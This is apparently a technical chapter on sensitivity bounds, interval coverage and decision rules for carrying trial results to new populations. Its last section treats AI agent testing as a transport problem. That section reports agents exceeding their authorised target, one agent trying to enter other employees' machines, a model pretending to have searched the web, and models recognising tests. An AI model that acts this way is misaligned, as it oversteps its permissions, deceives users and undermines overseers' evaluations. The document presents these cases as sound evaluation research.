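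Analysts can fix the range before they see the outcomes, in a plan that names the sensitivity parameter, its largest value, the covariates for benchmarking and the smallest effect worth having. This makes it harder to adjust the limit until the interval excludes zero. The limit can still be wrong, since a company can commit in advance to one that is too small. Analysts also can't do this for trials whose results are already published, such as the microcredit studies.

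An analyst who reports results for every value of the parameter has fewer choices to make. Asiaee and colleagues recommend showing the whole curve of bounds as Λ increases, along with the tipping point and any benchmarks. For methods with two parameters, Huang maps every combination that would cancel the effect. In Omaha, a hidden variable with an $R^2$ of 0.25 would need a correlation of 0.93 with the individual effects to do so, but one with an $R^2$ of 0.75 would need only 0.31. The company and its critic could agree on this map and still disagree about where the truth lies on it. The analyst still has to choose the scale, however, and the same result can look fragile on one scale and robust on another.

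When an analysis combines several restrictions, a curve for one parameter may not show the assumption that matters most. Adding the restrictions one at a time, as Boyarsky and colleagues did for Bosnia, lets readers who reject one of them use the wider interval computed before it was added.

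## Do the reported intervals contain the true effect?

A company that sets Λ = 1.05 in the running example gets bounds of 9.7 to 18.1 points. The true effect is 6 points, so the bounds would miss it even if the trial had a million participants. The allowed departure is too small, and only a larger Λ can fix that.

With Λ = 1.10, unlimited data would give bounds of 5.4 to 21.8 points, which just contain the true effect of 6 points, but a real trial can only estimate these bounds. If the estimated lower bound has a standard error of 4 points, it will be above 6 in about 44% of trials, and the reported interval will then exclude the true effect. With a trial 100 times as large, the standard error falls to 0.4 points and this happens about 7% of the time.

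Asiaee and colleagues also distinguish bounds that miss the true effect because Λ is too small from bounds that miss it because of sampling error. Collecting more data reduces sampling error, but it makes bounds with too small a Λ more certain to miss. With Λ = 1.05 and a standard error of 4 points, about 18% of trials would produce bounds that contain the true effect by luck. With a standard error of 0.4 points, practically none would.

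### Confidence intervals for bounds

For a single estimate, a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Bounds have two ends, so the analyst has to decide whether the interval should capture the whole identified set or only the true effect inside it. Guido Imbens and Charles Manski drew this distinction in 2004, in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*.

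Take the bounds for Λ = 1.17, which are −1.0 to 26.7 points, and suppose for simplicity that each end has a standard error of 4 points. The analyst extends each end outwards by a multiple of the standard error:

| What the interval should contain | Multiple | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The whole identified set | 1.96 | −8.8 to 34.5 |
| The one true effect | 1.645 | −7.6 to 33.3 |

To contain the whole identified set, the interval must reach at least as far as the set at both ends. Placing each end 1.96 standard errors beyond the estimated bound leaves a 2.5% chance that it falls short, so the chance that either end falls short is at most 5%.

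The true effect can't be at both ends of the bounds at once. If it is at the lower end, −1.0, the interval misses it when the estimated lower end is more than 1.645 standard errors too high, which happens 5% of the time. The upper end is almost seven standard errors away, so it almost never causes a miss. The interval misses less often when the true effect is well inside the bounds. For the actual value of 6 points, it would miss in about one trial in 3,000.

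The interval for the true effect is usually the relevant one, since the target population has only one average effect. The wider interval suits an analyst who wants to report the full range of effects that the assumptions allow.

Choosing an interval for the whole identified set or one for the true effect can change the conclusion. Suppose the estimated transported effect is 14 points with a standard error of 3.4, and the analyst allows a bias of up to 8 points in either direction, so the estimated bounds are 6 and 22. The interval for the whole set starts at −0.7 and the interval for the true effect starts at 0.4, so only the second supports the claim that the treatment helps on average.

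In their paper on omitted modifiers, Asiaee and colleagues recommend a cautious interval, which extends both ends of an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the transported effect by the largest allowed bias. Huang suggests fixing the sensitivity parameters and then *bootstrapping*, which means repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the data. Asiaee and colleagues prove that the estimated likelihood-ratio bounds approach the correct bounds as the samples grow, but they leave confidence intervals for these bounds to future work.

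### When 1.645 is too small

The smaller multiple works only when the bounds are wide compared with the standard error. At Λ = 1 the bounds shrink to a point, and an interval using 1.645 would contain the true effect only 90% of the time. Let $k$ be the width of the bounds divided by the standard error, and let $Z$ be a draw from a standard bell curve. If the errors at the two ends move together, the right multiple $m$ satisfies

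$$\Pr\big(-(m+k) \le Z \le m\big) = 0.95.$$

| Width of the bounds, in standard errors | Multiple |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 1.65 |

The multiple falls quickly, so 1.645 is accurate enough once the bounds are about two standard errors wide.

This formula treats the width as known, but the analyst usually has to estimate it. Jörg Stoye showed in 2009 that the Imbens–Manski interval relies on very precise estimates of the width when the true width is close to zero. Such precision is plausible for the likelihood-ratio bounds, because both ends use the same participants and the analyst sets Λ. It is less plausible when sampling error can make the bounds look much narrower than they are, as may have happened in the microcredit exercise. An analyst who is unsure can use 1.96 at both ends, which works for any width if the errors at each end follow a bell curve.

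The reported intervals don't always contain the true effect. Many bounds are the larger or smaller of two estimates, and in the running example the two are almost equal. With Λ = 1.17, the lowest treated success rate is the larger of 54/1.17 = 46.15% and 100 − 1.17 × 46 = 46.18%. Sampling error decides which is larger in a given trial, so always taking the larger pushes the estimate up. With 420 people in each arm, it does so by only about 0.3 percentage points on average. The error can be much greater when a bound is the largest of dozens of noisy estimates, and the confidence interval then starts too high.

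None of these corrections helps if the limit on the departure is too small, because the 95% level accounts only for sampling error. If analysts choose a large enough limit in 80% of studies, the guaranteed coverage of their 95% intervals across all studies is only 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%.

### Coverage in simulations

In a simulation, researchers know the true effect, so they can calculate the share of intervals that contain it, called the *coverage*. To test the likelihood-ratio bounds, Asiaee and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials with 500 participants each and target samples of 1,000 people. A hidden modifier differed between the two populations, and the true target effect was 2.25. The bounds did not account for sampling error.

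| Λ | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 68.6% | 0.74 |
| 1.4 | 97.6% | 1.36 |
| 1.5 | 99.3% | 1.63 |
| 1.6 | 100% | 1.89 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 2.76 |

At Λ = 1, the interval is a single number, and an estimate on a continuous scale almost never equals the true value exactly. Asiaee and colleagues attribute the near-zero coverage at Λ = 1 to the failure of the transport assumption, but coverage would have been near zero even if the assumption had been true.

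The rise in coverage from 68.6% to 97.6% also mostly reflects sampling error. The stated design implies that the transported estimate averages 2.00, a bias of 0.25. At Λ = 1.2 the bounds extend about 0.37 on either side of the estimate, more than enough to cover that bias. With unlimited data, a Λ of about 1.13 would have been sufficient. Almost a third of the intervals at 1.2 missed the true effect because the estimates varied from trial to trial, and raising Λ to 1.4 made the intervals wide enough to allow for that variation.

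Analysts therefore can't simply copy Λ = 1.4, because the Λ needed to reach the same coverage falls as trial size increases. An ordinary bootstrap interval that assumed no departure had an average width of 0.80 and covered the true effect about 70% of the time. The bounds with Λ = 1.2 had nearly the same width and coverage. In this simulation, higher values of Λ improved coverage by widening the bounds.

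Asiaee and colleagues also varied how much the hidden modifier differed between the populations. Quadrupling this difference raised the Λ needed for 95% coverage only from 1.4 to 1.7, but it raised the largest likelihood ratio, excluding the most extreme 1% of outcomes, from about 1.5 to 5.9.

At Λ = 1.5, coverage was also high for linear, nonlinear, binary and heavy-tailed outcomes, at between 98.9% and 99.9%. Most of the simulations used the correct weights for the recorded covariates, which a real analyst would have to estimate. Estimating the weights made little difference in a separate check, even when the estimates used only one of the five covariates. However, the two populations differed only moderately on those covariates.

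Coverage changed more abruptly for the bounds based on strength and imbalance. It was 0% when the limit on the hidden modifier's strength was below the true value, and 100% when the limit equalled the true value. This suggests that sampling error had almost no effect, because the true effect is at the edge of the bounds when the limit is exactly right, and even small random errors would make the bounds miss it about half the time.

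When Asiaee and colleagues added ordinary 95% sampling intervals to these bounds, coverage was 100% even with the strength limit set to zero, which makes no allowance for a hidden modifier. That simulation therefore can't show that the allowance improves on an ordinary confidence interval.

A bigger limitation is that these tests build in the assumptions they test. The researchers create a hidden modifier that fits, or nearly fits, the method's model, then raise the limit until the intervals are wide enough. This is a useful check of the mathematics and code, but it doesn't show whether real departures have the assumed form, or whether an analyst who doesn't know the true effect would choose a large enough limit.

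### One job-training site predicting fifteen others

Testing the intervals on real data requires measured outcomes in the target population. Huang had these outcomes for the job-training study and used one site's trial to predict the effect on earnings at the other 15. Researchers surveyed participants about their earnings 18 months after assigning access to the programme.

The test in Omaha, described earlier, went well. An appendix repeats it for Corpus Christi, Texas, which Huang chose as an example of a more sensitive site:

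| | Omaha | Corpus Christi |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the site's trial | 636 | 524 |
| Estimate before reweighting | \$1,110 | −\$210 |
| Estimate after reweighting | \$1,360 | \$730 |
| Measured effect at the other 15 sites | \$1,250 | \$1,370 |
| Error after reweighting | +\$110 | −\$640 |
| Robustness value | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Largest benchmark bias | −\$630 | +\$480 |

In Corpus Christi, reweighting removed about 60% of the original error, but the estimate was still about half the measured effect. Huang points out that the site with the lower robustness value had the larger error, as the sensitivity analysis would suggest. With only two sites, chance alone would produce that ordering half the time.

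The low robustness value in Corpus Christi also suggested that the programme might not work at the other sites, but its actual effect there was nearly twice the estimate. By Huang's formula, an error of \$640 would require a hidden variable whose omission explained about 12% of the variation in both the ideal weights and the individual effects.

Huang doesn't turn the benchmarks into an interval, but a simple one would allow a bias as large as the largest benchmark, in either direction. This gives \$730 to \$1,990 for Omaha, which contains the measured effect, and \$250 to \$1,210 for Corpus Christi, which doesn't contain the measured \$1,370. If the benchmarks kept their signs, the Corpus Christi interval would fall even further below \$1,370. The largest benchmarks, for being Black and for having finished high school, indicated that the estimate might be too high, and no covariate indicated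 that it could be too low by more than \$30.

The Andrews–Oster approximation would have done better. The total difference between the site and the target was about 1.7 times the change from reweighting in Corpus Christi, where hidden differences worked in the same direction as measured ones, and about 0.6 times in Omaha. Intervals calculated with Φ from 0 to 2 would have contained the measured effect in both cases. But that range is easy to choose in hindsight, and the resulting interval for Corpus Christi, −\$210 to \$1,670, includes zero.

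Two wider limits on the bias would also have given intervals that contain the measured effect, but neither interval would help anyone decide whether to fund job training. In Huang's extreme scenario, where the errors in the weights are as closely related to individual effects as mathematically possible, the bias for Omaha could reach \$34,800. Assuming a correlation of only 0.5 between the ideal weights and the effects reduces this to \$4,840.

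Sampling error makes both tests hard to interpret. Huang's figures imply that the weights in Corpus Christi were very uneven, so its 524 women provided about as much information as 160 equally weighted ones. If earnings had a standard deviation of \$6,000, the reweighted estimate would have a standard error of roughly \$1,000 in Corpus Christi and \$670 in Omaha. An error of \$640 could then be due to chance alone. The close match in Omaha could also be due to chance, if sampling error happened to cancel a real bias.

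The two sites are also a small part of the available data. *External validity*, a tutorial for the R package senseweight, uses a version of the job-training data that is included in the package and covers the individual sites. Other researchers could use this version to repeat the exercise at the remaining 14 sites and count how many intervals miss the true effect.

### Other tests against measured outcomes

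Few of the methods described so far have been checked against real outcomes. Asiaee and colleagues tested their likelihood-ratio bounds only on simulated data and call a real case study "an important next step".

Besides Huang's two sites, Gechter used remedial teaching trials in two Indian cities to predict each other, Nie and colleagues did the same with two California counties, and the microcredit exercise held out Bosnia and Morocco. That makes eight predictions from four research teams. Even if all eight intervals were independent and contained the measured effect, true coverage could still be as low as about 69%. Ruling out coverage below 95% at the usual confidence level would take 59 successes in a row. The eight predictions are also not fully independent, because several pairs use the same data in both directions.

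The number of successes among the eight is also hard to determine, because Gechter tried several limits, as did Nie and colleagues, and whether the bounds contained the measured effect depended on which limit they used.

The psychology replication projects provide far more comparisons, but these are between laboratories that were trying to run the same experiment. Although the Corpus Christi site belonged to a single national programme, its estimate was wrong by almost half of the effect it was meant to predict.

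## What should a decision maker do when the bounds include both benefit and harm?

A health ministry that trusts the bounds of −1.0 to +26.7 points still needs a decision rule to choose whether to offer the treatment. Compared with treating nobody, treating everyone could lead to anywhere from one fewer success per 100 people to almost 27 more.

Suppose the ministry knows that 40% of the target population would succeed without the treatment, and cares only about the number of successes. (With a known untreated rate, a likelihood-ratio limit of about 1.38 gives almost exactly these bounds.) The ministry can treat any share $a$ of the population, chosen at random. If the true effect is $\tau$, the success rate changes by $a\tau$.

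### Three rules applied to the same bounds

Under *maximin*, the ministry picks the action with the best worst case. Treating a share $a$ could lower the success rate by $1.0 \times a$ points, while treating nobody can't lower it, so the ministry keeps the status quo. It would do the same even if the bounds were −0.1 to +60 points.

A *Bayesian* ministry puts a probability distribution over the effects within the bounds and maximizes the expected number of successes. If every effect from −1.0 to 26.7 is equally likely, the expected effect is about 12.9 points and the ministry treats everyone. It would have to be very pessimistic to treat nobody. If −1.0 and 26.7 were the only possible effects, for example, it would have to give −1.0 a probability above 96%.

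The choice of distribution matters more if side effects make the treatment worthwhile only when its effect exceeds 10 points. If all effects within the bounds are equally probable, the ministry should still treat. But if the probability is highest at −1.0 and falls in a straight line to zero at 26.7, the expected effect is 8.2 points and the ministry should treat nobody.

*Regret* is the gap between the result of an action and the result of the best action for the true effect. If the effect is positive, the best action is to treat everyone, so treating a share $a$ loses $(1-a)\tau$. If it is negative, the best action is to treat nobody, and the loss is $a|\tau|$. With a lower bound $L$ below zero and an upper bound $U$ above it, the largest possible losses are $(1-a)U$ and $a|L|$. Treating more people reduces one and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are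 equal:

$$(1-a)\,U = a\,|L| \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = \frac{U}{U+|L|} = \frac{26.7}{26.7+1.0} \approx 96\%.$$

This is the *minimax-regret* rule, which Manski favours and derives in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*.

| Rule | Share treated | Largest fall in success rate (points) | Largest regret (points) | Regret at the true effect of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0% | 0 | 26.7 | 6.0 |
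| Bayesian, equal probabilities | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 96% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.2 |

Maximin favours the status quo here because the untreated success rate is known. When these bounds first appeared, with Λ = 1.17, that rate was also uncertain. The success rate could be as low as 46.0% with the treatment and 34.1% without it, so a ministry that maximizes the worst-case success rate would treat everyone. The share treated under minimax regret is 96% in both versions, because it depends only on the bounds for the difference between the two success rates.

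### When the trial is also small

The rules above treat the bounds as known, but a real trial only estimates them. *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments* (Stoye, 2012) analyses the choice when the trial is both noisy and unrepresentative. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (Qiu and Stoye, 2026) restates the result for a simple model in which the trial's estimate is normally distributed around the trial's true effect $\mu$, with standard error $\sigma$, and the target effect is within $k$ points of $\mu$. A larger $k$ means a weaker link between trial and target.

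If $k$ is at most $\sigma\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 1.25 standard errors, the minimax-regret rule is to treat everyone when the estimate is positive and nobody when it is negative, which is what the ministry would do if the transport assumption held. If $k$ is larger, the ministry should treat only a fraction of people when the estimate is close to zero.

The threshold comes from checking when it is risky to follow the sign of the estimate. Suppose the target effect is $\mu+k$, the highest value allowed, and is positive. The ministry wrongly withholds the treatment whenever the estimate is negative, so its expected regret is

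$$(\mu+k)\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $z$. At $\mu=0$ this equals $k/2$, and its slope there is $\tfrac12 - k/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. Once $k$ exceeds 1.25 standard errors, the slope is negative, so regret rises above $k/2$ when the trial's effect is slightly below zero. Treating a fraction of people keeps the worst case at $k/2$. In a noisy trial with a true effect near zero, the sign of the estimate is already close to a coin flip, so deliberate randomization adds nothing.

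Suppose a trial estimates a benefit of 5 points and the ministry allows a departure of up to 10, which gives estimated bounds of −5 to 15. One version of the minimax-regret rule raises the treated share in a straight line, from zero at an estimate of $-k^*$ to 100% at $k^*$, where $k^* = k\,[1-2\Phi(-k^*/\sigma)]$. The treated share then depends on the standard error:

| Standard error of the trial (points) | Share treated |
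|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 7 | 89% |
| 8 | 100% |

A less precise trial can lead to a bolder decision because minimax regret depends on a rule's average result over all the estimates the trial could have produced, and noisy estimates already make the rule's decisions vary.

As $k$ grows, a given estimate has less effect on the treated share, which approaches one half. With the worst-case bounds of −100 to +100 points, the formula gives exactly 50%, and the ministry should ignore the trial.

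At the other extreme, when the trial is very large, only the uncertainty about the link remains. For that case, *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) recommends putting the estimated bounds directly into the population formula.

### Why theory leaves so many rules standing

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026), by the same three economists, covers a much wider class of problems, including trials from several countries. It starts with the weakest test of a good rule, which is whether the rule is *admissible*. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. When a single trial identifies the target effect, the only admissible rules are those that treat people when the estimate is above some cutoff,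 but every rule is admissible when the sign of the effect can remain unknown even with unlimited data.

If a new rule treats more people on average than an old one at some trial effect compatible with both benefit and harm in the target, it does worse when the target effect is negative. If it treats fewer, it does worse when the target effect is positive. It can avoid doing worse in either case only by treating the same share on average as the old rule at every such trial effect. With normally distributed estimates, the two rules must then be identical. Even the perverse rule of treating people only when the trial finds harm is therefore admissible.

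Maximin is a poor guide for choosing between rules because, under mild conditions, keeping the status quo is optimal whatever the data show. Minimax regret uses the data, but when $k$ is large enough, infinitely many rules share the lowest worst-case regret. Suppose the estimate is 12 points, the standard error $\sigma$ is 1 and $k$ is 10, so the estimated bounds are 2 to 22. The straight-line rule treats everyone. Another optimal rule, which goes back to Stoye's paper, treats a share $\Phi\big(12/\sqrt{2k^2/\pi-\sigma^2}\big)$, or about 94%, even though the estimated bounds exclude harm.

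Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of minimax-regret rules, the straight-line rule randomizes over the narrowest range of estimates. The largest departure at which this rule still has the ministry treat everyone is therefore an alternative to the usual tipping point. For an estimate of 5 points with a standard error of 4, the bounds include zero once $k$ reaches 5, but the ministry should keep treating everyone until $k$ is about 6.3.

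Qiu and Stoye apply the rule to a Colombian programme that subsidized college for students above a cutoff on an ability measure. They consider whether to raise the cutoff. The data show the programme's effect on students at the cutoff, but raising it would also exclude students further above it. If those students respond like the ones at the cutoff, the change would lose about \$6,350 per excluded student. Qiu and Stoye limit how fast the effect can change with ability, and try three limits for each of three increases in the cutoff. In five of the nine cases, the rule is to leave the cutoff unchanged. In the other four, the rule is to raise the cutoff with a probability of 6% to 24%. They admit that the limits are ad hoc, and the probability depends heavily on them.

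### Objections to each rule

The main objection to maximin is that it is too cautious. In the running example, the ministry gives up as many as 27 successes per 100 people to avoid losing one. That could make sense if the possible harm were death and the benefit were minor, but then the ministry should count a death as worse than a missed benefit, which it can do under any of the rules. Manski adds, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, that a society that always defers to the status quo may never learn whether an innovation is better.

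Critics of the Bayesian rule object that its answer depends on a distribution nobody can check. More trial data can't correct that distribution, because every effect within the bounds fits the data equally well. Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg (2016) accept this in *Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity*, arguing that decisions about places outside an experiment remain subjective even with large samples.

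Minimax regret does not require a probability distribution over the possible effects, but someone still has to make a subjective choice of bounds. If the ministry raises Λ from 1.17 to 1.5 in the original example, the bounds become −24.0 to 42.7 and the treated share falls from 96% to 64%. A Bayesian who considers all effects within the bounds equally likely treats everyone in both cases. Minimax regret is easier to defend when people can agree on a range but not on probabilities within it.

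Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, raises two further problems with minimax rules. The worst cases that determine a rule are sometimes implausible, and the rule's guarantee covers the average result over all possible samples, not the recommendation from the sample in hand.

The most controversial feature is giving similar people different treatments by lottery. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance of getting each treatment, though he concedes that people end up treated unequally. The lottery protects against gross errors, much as spreading money over several assets protects an investor. The amount of protection depends on the bounds. With bounds of −14 to +14, treating half the population cuts the largest regret from 14 points to 7. With bounds of −1.0 to +26.7, treating 96% instead of everyone cuts it only from 1.0 to 0.96, which seems too small a reduction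 to justify a lottery.

A ministry that rules out lotteries can use the all-or-nothing rule in *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (2021). When the bounds are known, that rule treats everyone if the upper bound is further from zero than the lower bound, as it is here. But according to *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023), if loss is measured by the square of regret, the best rule treats only a fraction of people, no matter how narrow the bounds are.

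The formulas also assume no interference. For a vaccine, treating half the population doesn't produce half the benefit of treating everyone, so the ministry would have to recalculate the regret of each share.

### When to gather target data first

Better information can't improve the outcome by more than the largest regret. In the running example, a ministry that treats everyone can lose at most 1.0 point, so perfect knowledge of the effect would gain at most 100 successes among 10,000 people. Withholding the treatment from all of them during a study could lose up to 2,670 successes. The ministry should therefore start treating people and study the effect at the same time. With bounds of −24.0 to 42.7, treating the minimax-regret share of people could still lose up to 15.4 points, or 1,540 successes among 10,000 people, so the case for doing a study first is much stronger.

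A larger trial in the original place is often the wrong study to run. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that once $k$ is large compared with the standard error, the smallest achievable worst-case regret no longer depends on the standard error. In the simple model, it is $k/2$. If the ministry allows a departure of 8 points, the minimum is 4 points, and a trial with about 120 people in each arm already reaches it at the running example's success rates. More participants would still help if the trial's effect is far from zero, but only evidence about the link between trial and target can lower the worst-case regret further.

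Sometimes that evidence is easy to collect without treating anyone. In the original example with Λ = 1.17, a survey of the target's untreated success rate raises the lower bound to 6.0 points, so the effect must be positive.

If the decision maker doesn't know how people in the target population respond to the treatment, finding out requires treating some of them. The lottery that makes minimax regret controversial can provide this information because it creates a randomized trial in that population. Suppose the ministry treats 96.4% of 10,000 people and leaves 360 untreated. If the success rates are 46% among the treated and 40% among the untreated, the estimated effect is 6 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.6, so the 95% confidence interval narrowly excludes zero.

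Under what Manski calls *adaptive diversification*, the ministry recalculates the bounds and the treated share for each new group of patients as results come in. Each group gets the minimax-regret share for the information available at the time, so nobody has to accept a worse allocation for the sake of later patients. The method requires that later groups respond like earlier ones and that outcomes appear quickly enough to inform the next decision. For a treatment judged by ten-year survival, the first results would come too late for most patients.

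Existing records from the target can help when an experiment would take too long. Pritchett and Sandefur, in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, found that non-experimental estimates from the place in question had a lower mean squared error than experimental estimates from elsewhere, on average across policies that included microcredit, migration and education. The result may not hold for any one policy. A ministry that relies on such records also has to set a limit on hidden confounding, rather than on how far the target departs from the trial.

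## How does an AI agent's test differ from its deployment?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, often over many steps. Developers test agents before release and use the results to predict how they will behave with real users. This is a transport problem, and its parts match the terms used for medical and social trials:

| Term | Meaning for an AI agent |
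|---|---|
| Treatment | A change of model, safeguard or instruction |
| Unit | One task, or one episode of work on it |
| Outcome | For example, whether the agent finishes the task or breaks a rule |
| Trial | The evaluation |
| Target population | The tasks that come up in real use |

The transport assumption is that, for each model, tasks with the same recorded features, such as subject, length and available tools, have the same distribution of outcomes in the evaluation as in real use.

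A tester can run the old and new models many times on copies of the same task, and so see the same unit both with and without the treatment, which a doctor can't do with a patient. The tester can therefore measure how much the effect varies from task to task, whereas Huang could only put an upper bound on that variation. However, these reruns cover only the tasks in the evaluation.

### Rates and effects

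An agent's violation rate is how often it breaks its rules, and the effect of changing its model is the resulting change in that rate. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. The effect of changing the model in this evaluation was therefore a reduction of 48 percentage points.

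Neither figure estimates the rate in real use, where many tasks are easier and safeguards are normally on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The effect can still be the same in real use if both models' failure rates fall by the same number of percentage points, but this is unlikely for an evaluation designed to provoke failures. Suppose the old model breaks a rule in 10% of test episodes and the new one in 4%, and both rates are ten times lower in real use. The effect shrinks from 6 percentage points to 0.6, although the new model still breaks the rule 60% less often than the old one.

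### Different tasks and users

Many safety evaluations use prompts that researchers picked because they tend to cause failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in real traffic after the new model's release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

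When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. This direction is the sign of the effect of switching models. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation predicted it correctly 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

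The simulation did less well against a simpler baseline, which assumes that every rate stays the same. For GPT-5.4, it beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. Many rates had barely changed, which makes the baseline hard to beat.

The mix of conversations also affected the average error, which rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when Williams and colleagues replaced recent traffic with public conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their target covered only part of real use, because they left out business customers, coding sessions and conversations with attached files.

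Reweighting can correct for a difference in the mix of tasks if the evaluation contains every kind of task found in deployment. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark made from companies' production tasks, reports scores of 62 out of 100 for technology research and 30 for human resources. An agent that spends 80% of its time on technology research and the rest on human resources would score about 56, and one with the opposite mix would score about 36.

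Reweighting can't make up for kinds of interaction that the evaluation left out. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the AI company Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave as a conversation develops. A user might slowly change the context until the model gives harmful information. A single-prompt evaluation contains no such conversations, so overlap fails.

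### Different tools, permissions and safeguards

A model's *scaffold* is the software around it that supplies its instructions and tools. In *AlphaEval*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 with one scaffold and 53.45 with another. The scaffold is a site-level variable, so testing more tasks with one scaffold can't show how the model would perform with another.

Williams and colleagues measured how much such differences matter. They first had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own conversations. Because the tasks and the model were the same as in real traffic, any remaining difference in the rates came from the software environment. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies in conversations from the previous model to isolate the influence of the tasks.

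The largest errors came mainly from the environment. In one kind of misbehaviour, the model used its browser as a calculator but acted as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between their sampling software and the software that served real users.

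Agents with many tools are harder to test realistically. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model saw a real and a simulated version of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the simulator had the right code files, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, although a better judge might still notice differences.

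Agents also vary in how long they are permitted to run without a person intervening. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. A good record under such close supervision is weak evidence of how the same agent would perform alone over hundreds of steps, because small mistakes that a person would have caught can build up.

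Several developers reported incidents in 2026 in which agents did things nobody had authorised, some during tests and some during internal use. In a post on the safety of long-running models, OpenAI describes replaying situations from internal use where an agent had pursued misaligned actions. New safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before. Because the replayed cases came from known failures, the results help show how well the safeguards handle such cases but don't give the rate of failure in ordinary work.

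One action that the new safeguards missed also shows how agents could affect one another. The agent found that a resource was missing, searched its user's other machines, and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines. Agents that share machines or code can change each other's results, which is the interference problem described earlier. A test that gives each agent its own sealed copy of the environment removes these spillovers, so it can't measure them.

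### A treatment that changes after the trial

AI models change within months, whereas medical researchers can usually assume that a drug will be the same next year. A trial that randomized people instead of tasks illustrates this difference. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them the treatment, access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 the internet with AI tools blocked.

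For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded in all three core tasks, which was the main outcome.

The effect was therefore −1.4 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −9 to +6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, so it was too small when few participants succeeded. There were some signs of a benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

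Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty about what AI does for novices now. The participants started with mid-2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to them on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. What "access to AI" meant therefore changed during the trial, and no participant used a 2026 model.

Other differences could raise or lower the effect. The models in the trial had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so a public version with them might help less. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. More skilled users might gain more, although people who used the models more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result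 as an estimate of the worst-case risk from leading models.

The sensible reading is that, in this trial, a particular set of models gave a particular group of novices little or no benefit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reading any single study this narrowly, because AI systems change quickly and their users differ widely.

A model's behaviour can change during deployment even if its name stays the same. In Williams and colleagues' data, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Developers had changed the models' standing instructions during deployment, and the mix of conversations had probably changed too. A test on release day may therefore not describe the system people are using a month later.

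### Agents that recognise a test

Patients know they are in a trial, and some may behave differently because of it. AI models can often work out that they are in a test, even when nobody tells them. In September 2025, OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reported that test recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that a broader behaviour, reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised, became more common in OpenAI's o3 and newer models during training meant only to improve their abilities.

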